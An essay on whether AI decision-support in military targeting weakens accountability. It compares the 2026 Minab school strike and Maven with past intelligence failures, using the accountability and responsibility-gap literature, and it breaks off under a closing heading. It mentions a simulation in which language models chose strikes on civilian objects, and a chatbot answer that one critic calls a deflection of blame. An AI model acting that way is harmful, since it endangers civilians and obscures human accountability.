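# Does AI weaken accountability for military errors? A comparison with past intelligence failures

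## What accountability requires, and where intelligence and AI enter a decision to strike

Armed forces choose most of their targets using information that others have gathered, and sometimes that information is wrong. An intelligence failure is a wrong or missing assessment by intelligence services that contributes to a harmful decision. The officials who made the decision can then explain that they acted on what the services told them. US and British officials gave this explanation after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when nobody found the weapons their services had described, and military spokesmen have given versions of it after air strikes that killed civilians.

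Software now does part of the work of gathering and sorting intelligence. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, merges intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces relied on it in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. A US strike that day hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, and the dispute over AI's part in it raised an old question in a new form: does relying on a machine let officials escape accountability more than relying on a human intelligence service did? Some writers think that AI opens a new gap in which nobody is responsible. Others see officials blaming the intelligence as they have before, with AI as the new thing to blame. Still others expect AI to make responsibility easier to trace. Following this disagreement requires a definition of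 accountability and some knowledge of how a strike comes about.

### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean openness or good conduct, but Bovens's definition is narrow enough that an observer can check whether it is met.

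Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, because an official who risks nothing is only giving out information. The consequences must be possible but need not follow, and they can be informal, such as a minister's resignation or a career ruined by bad publicity. Publishing documents or issuing a press statement of regret after a strike is not enough by itself, because neither obliges anyone to answer a particular body's questions.

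It also matters which forum someone must answer to. Bovens lists legislatures, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups as forums. An officer may have to answer to a superior and an inspector general in private, while no one outside the armed forces can ask the officer anything.

A forum may also struggle to find the right actor to hold responsible when many people contributed to an outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways to address it: hold to account the organisation, the official at the top, any member of the organisation, or each person in proportion to what he or she did. He thinks the last is the fairest, but it is also the one that requires the forum to reconstruct who did what.

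This problem is severe in strikes, with or without AI. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, draws on a description by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan in which the specialist who prepared the target can feel that the commander pressed for an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander can believe that the estimate was within the limits and the information was good. Everyone can attribute the deaths to the file or to a shortfall in the intelligence. A policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), treats each person, decision and technology leading to a strike as a point where accountability can succeed or fail, so every added component is one more point to examine.

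Three neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from accountability:

- Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame, which depends on what the person knew and controlled. It can exist though no one ever asks.
- Legal liability concerns whether a rule of law allows a court to punish someone or order payment.
- Blame is the criticism that people in fact direct at someone or something, deserved or not.

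Accountability is different from blame. An analyst who neglected a file may deserve blame but never have to answer for it, while an officer who is cleared by a searching inquiry has still been held to account. Legal liability is an especially poor proxy for accountability in war. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and that criminal liability requires someone to have acted wilfully. A criminal court is therefore unlikely to hold anyone to account for most mistaken strikes.

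### One target, from raw data to review

The United States has set out its targeting procedure in unusual detail, mostly in two Joint Chiefs of Staff documents. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives the general doctrine, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) governs the files on targets. Both are older than the current AI tools, so they describe the process to which those tools were added.

Suppose satellite images and intercepted calls lead an analyst to think that a warehouse holds missiles. The analyst records its location and function in the Modernized Integrated Database, a shared store of such records. For some records, only a designated organisation can make changes, and everyone else must request them.

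A command or agency then nominates the warehouse as a possible target. Staff open an electronic folder to hold a description of it, the sources, the expected effect of an attack and any nearby sites the attack might damage. A separate reviewer checks that the folder is complete.

The intelligence agencies then vet each candidate. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency each vote on whether the building has the function recorded in the folder, not on whether to attack it. They may agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. A session should cover about 20 candidates and normally takes ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases.

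Vetting is optional, though in 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised commanders against skipping it. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs reserved it for targets at high risk of mistaken description or with a possible civilian use, because the agencies could not examine everything. Under the 2018 doctrine, the agencies' answers clarify the risk of a strike and are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk". This seems important for any later argument about blame, because a commander who says afterwards that the intelligence was wrong is pointing to a risk that the commander already bore under the doctrine.

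Target validation is the check before a strike that a proposed target fits the commander's objectives and guidance, and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the force's rules of engagement. The commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, validates the target after hearing from a legal adviser. A warehouse, for example, counts as a "target" only after this step. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander approves a ranked list of targets. If the expected harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. A unit then plans and carries out the strike. For targets that appear at short notice, forces compress these steps, usually into the current 24-hour period.

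The last phase, combat assessment, covers how effective the strike was, what it damaged, and whether to strike again. An inquiry into who made a mistake is separate.

Each command sets a date after which intelligence on a target counts as too old. When a target passes that date, staff must notify the officer who validates targets and take the target off the list, and it should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Practice may have been much laxer. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who, in a documentary, recalled a requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but said that facility records went years without review and that managers knew and accepted this. This is one former employee's testimony, though press reports also describe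 staff who knew that parts of the database were out of date.

Maven is involved in nearly every step of a decision to strike. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, and it suggests which unit should strike and with what munitions. Since late 2024, when the military connected it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, commanders have been able to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, Maven can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The table shows where a person could introduce an error and where such a system could.

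| Step | A human error | An AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | An analyst reads an unclear image as the thing he or she expects | A model misclassifies an object that was rare in its training data |
| Database entry | Nobody updates the record when a building changes use | The system merges the old record into a picture that looks current |
| Nomination | Staff put forward a site on thin evidence | The system lists many sites by a faulty criterion |
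| Vetting and validation | A reviewer trusts the folder and skips the sources | A generated summary leaves out a doubt that the sources contain |
| Approval | Planners underestimate how many civilians are nearby | The system recommends an unsuitable munition |
| Strike | The crew misses people arriving at the site | A display gives an object the wrong label |
| Review | Staff accept the unit's own account of the damage | The system misreads a report and lists the site again |

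Few of these errors are confined to one row. Failing to update a record is a human failure, but software can carry the outdated information into a strike order faster than a person would have. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the main danger is that AI can make bad information more deadly even when it didn't create it.

The person who reviews a machine's output may accept it despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Crootof gives an example that predates modern AI. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. A fighter is about half the size of an airliner, and the crew had data that contradicted the label, but they fired and killed 290 people.

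Speed probably makes this worse. Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days. At 20 candidates a session, vetting that many would take some 650 sessions. This comparison is rough, because vetting is optional and some of the targets may have been on lists for years, but it gives an idea of the strain. Branka Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that under such pressure human judgement could become a matter of procedure. Woodcock and Dorsey likewise expect operators to end up approving what the system proposes. Their argument rests on how the systems work and on press reports, and they give no figures for how often officers reject a proposed target. Deference to machines is not unique, since a commander also has strong reasons to defer to a folder that four intelligence agencies have endorsed.

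### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the writing on AI and responsibility in war concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. The cases compared here instead involve decision-support systems, which gather data and propose targets or actions for a human to approve or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and cautions that an objection to one type of military AI may not hold for another.

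Accountability differs considerably between autonomous weapons and decision support. An autonomous weapon may hit the wrong building without any person ever having considered that building. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapons, finds the usual forms of accountability insufficient for them. With decision support, somebody approved the target, and a forum can ask that person why.

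Bo doubts the distinction is so firm. Up to the moment of attack, both kinds of system can work the same way, by matching sensor data against a stored profile of a target, and a military could convert one into the other by removing the approval step. If an approval takes only a few seconds, there may also be little to ask the approver about. But there is still an approver, and there are still people who decided how many targets one officer should review in an hour.

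### The baseline

The claim that AI has weakened accountability implies that there used to be more of it. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and they generally go unpunished under the law. In his view, an accountability gap that comes with AI should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one.

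Bo replies that nobody can say whether machines do better than humans, because statistics on human error in targeting are lacking. Bo also argues that human and machine errors are linked, so they cannot be cleanly separated, and that the existing gap is not inevitable, so its age is a poor reason to accept it.

Heller's test still seems the right one for deciding whether AI has "weakened" accountability. Bo's last reply does not contradict it, because accountability could be bad without AI having made it worse. The missing statistics matter less here than in a comparison of accuracy, because this comparison depends on how governments treated the people involved after similar errors without AI. For the best-known cases, much of that is on the public record. There were also many earlier errors. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of the cases of civilian harm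 in Afghanistan to misidentification.

It is harder to answer the objection that errors cannot be reliably linked to AI. The USS Vincennes was using a computerized combat system when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so even cases from before AI can involve automation. In recent cases, it is often unclear what the software contributed. Researchers can also study only the cases that journalists or investigators exposed, and officials may behave differently when no one is looking.

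### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case, with or without AI:

1. What did officials say had gone wrong?
2. Whom or what did they blame?
3. Who suffered a penalty?
4. Did the government publish its findings?

They follow Bovens's definition fairly closely. Officials' statements are their account. Whom or what they blamed shows whether they engaged in blame-shifting, which means directing criticism for a harm away from oneself and towards another person, body or thing. Penalties are the most visible consequences, and publication affects whether anyone outside the government can question and judge the account.

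Penalties and published reports are imperfect signs of accountability. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so the absence of penalties is not by itself a failure of accountability. It is a failure if no forum could have imposed penalties, or if officials kept the facts from the forum that could. A published report may name no one.

The cases also differ in kind. A national assessment used to justify a war is a judgement on a disputed question. Agencies argue over it, and leaders, who may press for the answer they want, then present it to legislatures and the public. A file on one building is one record among hundreds of thousands. Few people read it, and its faults typically come from neglect. A failed assessment is likely to lead to a parliamentary or congressional inquiry, while a bad file is likely to lead to a military investigation whose report may stay secret. These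 differences make it a mistake to compare the penalties directly or to assume that the two kinds of error have the same causes. We can compare with more confidence what officials did with the faulty information afterwards, and whether it served them as an excuse.

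## The view that AI creates a new gap in responsibility

When an official says that the intelligence was wrong, some analyst or agency normally made the mistake. Some philosophers think that AI can cause harms for which someone seems to deserve blame, although no person meets the conditions for it. They call this a responsibility gap. The claim is about moral responsibility, but it also matters for accountability, because a forum that finds nobody at fault has little reason to impose consequences on anyone.

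The argument began with machines that act alone. Later writers extended it to decision-support systems.

### Matthias: nobody could have known

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the common view that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. The maker's instructions describe what the machine will do, and an operator who follows them takes responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the maker's.

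Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars. A technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss as an accident. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes, storing a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. It also falls into a hole. This time the operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

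The general argument has three steps:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could know and control what it would do.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its user can fully inspect or predict.
3. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

The second step depends on how these systems work. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts or rules. Engineers can only test it on examples. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so their designers have to permit mistakes. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to face the gap in responsibility.

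It may be impossible to predict which building a system will mislabel, but testers can estimate how often it will mislabel one. Matthias dismisses this reply because a statistic does not guarantee against error. His dismissal seems too quick, since we blame a drunk driver for taking a risk even though he cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all since superseded, chose military actions. All three attacked civilian objects, but one averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and another 0.90. Drinkall calls the behaviour unpredictable, but concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If a test can reveal such a difference in advance, the officials who choose the model have some of the knowledge they would need to be blamed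 for what it does. This argument is strongest for a model that does not change after training, because soldiers then use the same system that was tested.

Other critics accept that gaps will occur but deny that they are a special problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss one such reply by Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable precaution for AI, so the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They are probably right about the present, but engineers and courts once had to work out standards for bridges too.

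### Sparrow: programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. His premise is that a war can be just only if somebody bears responsibility for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. In his view, respect for an enemy requires at least this much, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. Sparrow allows for individual accidents, but he objects to any weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to find a responsible person.

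Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine made no targeting error and had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. He considers three candidates for the blame.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the people who sent it into battle anyway took on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor wanted, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

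Sparrow agrees that commanders are responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that is merely unpredictable. An officer who fires long-range artillery, for example, accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. But Sparrow denies that this responsibility extends to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.

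Sparrow argues that a machine can be blamed only if it can be punished, and punished only if it can suffer. Soldiers could dismantle the aircraft, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the aircraft on learning that it was innocent. A machine we would feel that way about would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die in place of soldiers. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues, by contrast, that AI systems can deserve blame. Even if that is correct, a blameworthy program could hardly answer to a court or legislature in a commander's place.

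Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. The comparison arguably weakens his argument, since most people would blame the commander who sent children to fight.

The main objection to Sparrow's argument is that commanders answer for choosing to deploy an unpredictable tool, much as they answer for artillery. An officer who can decide whether to send a weapon controls whether it harms anyone, even without controlling how. An officer who knows that the weapon is unpredictable knows the fact that matters most to that decision. The philosopher Seumas Miller likewise holds that unpredictability need not rule out the use of self-learning weapons under restricted conditions.

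One of two serious answers to this objection concerns what commanders understand. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, at least one person who designs or deploys a system must understand both what it can do and why others might justly blame that person for its effects. According to the paper, it is doubtful that military commanders currently meet either condition. This might excuse an individual officer, but it seems to move the blame to whoever issued the weapon without adequate training.

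The other answer is harder to dismiss. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes cases in which everyone does what they reasonably can to foresee failures, and the weapon still carries out an unlawful attack. The commander made a defensible choice that went wrong. This does look like a gap, but a narrow one. An honest mistake by a careful human analyst leaves the same gap, so by Heller's test, AI makes things worse only if such cases become more common or more deadly.

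### Four gaps, and the demand for punishment

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, illustrated here with examples from a strike, though their own examples are mostly civilian.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Nobody could have foreseen that the system would misread this building |
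| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | An officer cannot tell a colleague why the system ranked the building so high |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A minister cannot answer a legislature because a company keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Poorly trained staff give in to pressure from superiors to rely on the system |

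Matthias and Sparrow write about a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call them "fatalists" for treating this gap as new and intractable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that large bureaucracies already produced it through the problem of many hands, and that AI makes it worse and adds technical opacity.

The public accountability gap matters most for comparing governments' conduct, because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition of it from Bovens. This gap can exist even when somebody clearly deserves blame. It also seems easier to close, since a government could refuse to buy software whose maker will not explain it to investigators.

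John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots cause more harm, he expects people to look for culprits among the robots and their makers. But a robot lacks the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers often lack the intention, recklessness or gross negligence that retribution requires. In those cases, people will want to punish someone, but neither the robot nor its makers will deserve it.

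Danaher thinks paying the victims is an easier problem. Lawmakers can make a robot's owner pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Neither measure helps with retribution, which depends on fault.

Danaher sets military cases aside, however, and says that robots which are little more than tools create no gap. His example is a remotely piloted drone, whose human controllers remain liable. By the same reasoning, software that only recommends targets would seem to create no gap either. His argument may still help explain public reactions, because people who want a culprit may settle for the wrong one. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation defines everyone's role. Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs blame in this way a "moral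 crumple zone".

### When a person approves the target

Matthias and Sparrow both doubt that adding a human approver solves the problem. Matthias argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. He adds that where a human expert is available to check every result, nobody needs the machine. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot would be responsible for destroying an aircraft because its icon was wrong, but he does not settle the question.

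*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024) gives the fullest treatment of decision support. Zeiser separates three questions that often have the same answer: who is to blame for a decision, who can explain and justify it, and whose decision it was. Philosophers have mostly discussed blame, but Zeiser thinks decision-support software mainly threatens ownership of the decision, which he calls attributability. A decision belongs to a person when it reflects that person's value judgements.

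Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter. On her own, she would weigh specialist skills against team spirit and staff diversity, and her choice would show what she cares about. Instead she uses a program that ranks the applicants, and she does not know exactly how it weighs their experience or education. If she follows the ranking, values that she never endorsed have shaped the result, and the decision is less hers. This is true even if the ranking happens to reflect her values, because she had no insight into the values behind it.

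The argument applies readily to targeting, although Zeiser's examples come from hiring, medicine and the courts. A system that ranks targets has to make trade-offs, such as between the value of destroying a site and the danger to people nearby. An officer who approves the first target on the list may never have thought about those trade-offs.

Zeiser extends the argument to systems that only describe. Suppose the software labels a building a probable missile store and leaves the decision to the officer. Its designers still had to decide what counts as a missile store, which images to train it on, and whether to risk more false alarms or more missed weapons. How sure a person wants to be before acting reflects their character, and the designers have partly settled that level of certainty in advance.

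An officer who relies on a human analyst also adopts someone else's judgements. Zeiser accepts this, since people constantly depend on testimony and on studies they did not conduct. He thinks machine learning may be worse because value judgements enter at many stages of development, often as designers' unrecorded intuitions. He treats the result as a matter of degree.

Even so, Zeiser says that someone who cannot justify a decision because they relied on an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence. An officer could therefore be at fault for an approval that was less their own decision. The opacity mainly weakens the officer's ability to explain the approval. To address this, Eva Schmidt, in *That wasn't me!*, proposes giving users the reasons behind a recommendation. A recruiter who follows the advice after seeing the reasons understands what the choice means morally, and others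 can hold that recruiter accountable. Zeiser is more cautious about current methods of explanation. A heat map, for example, shows which part of an image influenced a model but not whether that influence was reasonable.

Kreuder (2026), in *Dodging Blame*, applies the idea of a responsibility gap to the Minab school strike and stresses that a gap can be small or large. In a scenario he labels speculation, software proposes the school as a target because of faulty intelligence, and staff fail to check it properly. Those who approve the strike should have scrutinised the output, but it looks objective and they have little time. The people who built or adopted the software are far removed from the strike, and investigators would have to trace them through old paperwork.

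Yet Kreuder also thinks it clear in principle that some of these people are responsible. He worries that nobody will be able to establish which of them are, or how far. This is weaker than Matthias's claim that no culprit exists, but it still means that a forum cannot identify the culprit or prove the fault. Radeljić (2026) makes a political version of the weaker claim in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, arguing that responsibility is spread so thinly among designers, engineers, controllers and leaders that a government can present deaths as an algorithm's error.

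The strong version seems hard to defend for decision-support software, because the person who gave approval could have refused, and a superior could have demanded more checks or kept the software out of the process. The weak version is quite plausible, but it needs some reason to think that the culprit is harder to identify when the error involves software than when it involves an intelligence agency.

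### What is supposed to be new

Writers who see a new gap point to several differences between software and a human analyst. Opacity is the most familiar, and perhaps the least convincing on its own. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US military study centre, replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. Matthias himself remarks that we can only infer what other people know from how they behave. In practice, though, a committee can ask an analyst what he or she believed at the time, while it needs technical experts and probably the company's cooperation to learn why a model produced a label.

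The volume and speed of AI targeting are a stronger argument for a responsibility gap. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes that commanders remain legally accountable whatever software they use, but can hardly exercise this responsibility when a system produces targets faster than people can review them. Human analysts worked more slowly, which limited how many unchecked targets could reach a commander. But whoever set the pace can be held responsible for it, so responsibility moves up the chain of command rather than disappearing.

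Private companies now do work that government employees used to do. The US decision-support projects Drinkall lists involve Palantir, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Scale AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such firms do not answer to the public and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. They cite Virginia Eubanks's research on US welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes. Intelligence agencies are also secretive, but they answer to a minister or president, and often to a legislative committee with access to secret files. A contractor may have no obligations to the government beyond its contract.

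Finally, nobody can punish software, whereas an analyst who could lose a career over a mistake has a reason to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people to take less care over safety if they can regularly escape blame, and Kreuder fears that the law of war will lose its power to deter. How much the inability to punish software matters depends on how often governments punished analysts and commanders for past mistakes.

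### What to expect if the view is right

The strong version implies that, in real cases, a competent inquiry with full access to the records would find that the software made an error, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or caught it, and that choosing to use the software was reasonable. Officials would truthfully blame the system, and nobody would suffer a penalty, even if the inquiry published its findings.

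If the weak version of this view is right, inquiries into errors involving AI would name fewer responsible people than inquiries into similar errors without it, and would more often cite the software's complexity or a company's secrecy as the reason. Penalties would be rarer or would fall on junior operators. The effect would also grow with the machine's share of the work, so responsibility would be harder to trace when a system recommends a strike than when it only sorts images.

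Tracing a bad strike to an outdated record or a skipped check would count against both versions of this view, because investigators would then have a person to question, whether or not software passed the error along. If that person went unpunished, the government's unwillingness to impose a penalty would be a more likely explanation than a gap in responsibility. When a government withholds its findings, outsiders cannot tell who was responsible, but that is not evidence that nobody was.

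## The view that blaming AI repeats the old habit of blaming intelligence

Officials blamed bad information for failed policies and mistaken strikes long before software proposed any targets. Some writers therefore see little new in the disputes about AI. They argue that people are still responsible for these errors, and that AI is only the latest thing that officials, and sometimes their critics, can blame instead.

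The strongest version of this argument is that officials want to avoid blame whatever tools they use, and that a large organisation gives them many ways to do so. An intelligence service can supply a wrong fact, an endorsement from experts and records that outsiders cannot see, and an AI system can supply much the same. On this view, if nobody answers for a strike that involved AI, probably nobody would have answered for it without AI either. Political scientists developed most of this reasoning from cases that did not involve AI.

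### Many hands

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, applied the problem of many hands to government. He thinks blaming whoever is in charge, or the organisation as a whole, distorts responsibility. He would judge officials individually, by asking whether each one's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

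Officials have an excuse for each of these tests. After a mistaken strike, the commander can plead ignorance because the file described the building as a military site. The analyst who wrote the file can say that someone else decided to attack. With AI, the commander can still plead ignorance, and an engineer can make the same argument as the analyst by saying they only built a tool that gives recommendations.

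Both excuses are weaker than they sound. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake even if they did not foresee that particular mistake. Some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Outdated records are surely among these faults, and mislabelled images now are too. Thompson also recommends describing a failure narrowly. Identifying who failed to check the date on a record is much easier than identifying who caused all the deaths in a strike, which may be impossible.

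The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created to investigate the government's failure to prevent the attacks of 2001, is some of the best evidence for this view. In their 567-page report, the commissioners described the failures but blamed no individual. They listed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without naming anyone who had failed to share it. One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the commissioners could have identified more of the people at fault. They chose not to name anyone even though they were investigating a failure by human agencies, with no opaque software to stop them.

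Thompson accepts that some of the problem would remain even after investigators trace every individual mistake, because the harm can be out of all proportion to what any one person did. It rarely helps when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", because these leaders typically suffer few consequences and the search for others at fault often ends there.

### How officials avoid blame

Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) explains why officials would make such excuses. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. Weaver lists eight ways to avoid blame, including passing a costly decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and spreading the blame among as many colleagues as possible. The American system of government may encourage this. According to *The Decline of Collective Responsibility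 in American Politics* (1980), formal powers are so fragmented that no official, not even the president, is individually responsible for what the government does, and every official is continually tempted to "pass the buck".

An intelligence service makes a convenient scapegoat. Its job is to establish facts, so leaders can present a bad decision as a factual error, and secrecy limits what its staff can say in their own defence. Software cannot respond to blame, and the company that sells it has a reason not to contradict an important customer. But software is a worse scapegoat when people demand punishment. A leader can satisfy that demand by dismissing an intelligence chief, whereas switching off a program punishes nobody and leads people to ask who bought it.

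In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood groups ways of avoiding blame into three strategies: managing how an event is presented, arranging who formally decides, and choosing policies that expose no one to blame.

Officials can describe a harm in words that suggest nobody made a bad choice. As Crootof points out, the United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan a "tragic incident", and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians a "tragic mistake". US investigators had called the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 "a tragic and regrettable accident". Calling a harm an intelligence failure can have the same effect, and "AI error" would work equally well. Crootof's examples are few, but they include one case in which a computer's label misled the crew and two in which people misread ambiguous information.

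The second strategy is to have someone else formally make the decision. A leader can have an intelligence agency certify an assessment, so that the judgement officially belongs to the agency. With AI, a leader can have software rank the targets and a junior officer approve them, so that the leader has neither chosen nor signed for them. US doctrine is meant to prevent the intelligence version of this strategy, since the commander bears the risk of a strike whatever the agencies answer during vetting. That rule may have little effect if no one enforces it afterwards.

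Policies that protect everyone from blame usually replace judgement with a rule. An armed force could approve any site that has enough matching intelligence reports, or any site that software scores highly enough. Either way, officers can say they followed the procedure. In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker (2026) cites the historian Theodore Porter's argument that organisations adopt numerical rules because numbers are easier to defend than judgement, not because they are more accurate. AI seems to suit this strategy especially well, because software can score everything on a map.

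### The choices behind an error

Several writers made this case about AI in 2026, mostly in response to the strike on the school in Minab. They argue that people made the important choices long before the strike.

Crootof thinks the choices that matter are about how the Pentagon selects targets. In August 2022 the department published a plan for reducing civilian harm, partly by using AI. It then adopted a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. Crootof thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake even if investigators confirm that AI played a part. She also wants a way to compensate civilians for accidents in war.

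She cannot show that the closed offices would have caught this error, and the investigation was still under way when she wrote. But she gives some reason to think that officials knew about the risks. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling Claude a supply chain risk. After such a warning, officials will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the risks, although this one concerned autonomous weapons rather than lists of targets.

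Baker is more interested in how people lost sight of the choices. In the days after the strike, legislators and journalists asked whether Claude had selected the school, which Baker considers the wrong question. Maven's older software for recognising images and combining sensor data does the detecting, while the language model summarises documents and answers queries. He argues that treating the strike as an "AI problem" gave "a place to hide" to the people who decided to speed up targeting, and to those who started the war or failed to stop it.

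Baker traces one such decision to US Army exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. In the exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each soldier.

His description of Claude's role is open to dispute. He relied on product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, while Klare reports that commanders used Claude to generate and rank lists of targets. If Klare is right, legislators had good reason to ask about Claude, although the answer would not excuse the people who decided how to use it. In Baker's account, unlike Weaver's and Hood's, officials did not need to shift the blame to the chatbot, because journalists and critics of AI had already turned their attention to it.

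In his chapter for DKI APCSS, Lukas Filler argues more broadly that any accountability gap AI creates results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically the same as ordering an attack based on an unverified report. He warns that scores and procedural checks can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that they authorised a killing without choosing it.

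Filler compares the commander to the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time. Her job was to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. This example shows that a military can impose strict responsibility, but not that it will do so when the victims are foreign civilians rather than its own sailors.

In the India Foundation's *Blaming the Algorithm*, Major General Dhruv Katoch argues that talk of automation bias can itself deflect blame. When the journalist Shane Harris asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets, the chatbot described the approval of the school strike as "automation bias with a human signature attached". Katoch calls this answer a deliberate deflection from a failure of command, and compares it to attempts to explain the My Lai massacre of 1968 as a communication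 error.

Katoch offers no evidence that anyone planned the chatbot's answer, and My Lai is a poor comparison because soldiers there murdered villagers deliberately. But he has a point about automation bias. The term describes how operators behave, so an explanation based on it alone leaves out whoever gave them the system, the workload and the training.

### Heller and Bo on the existing gap

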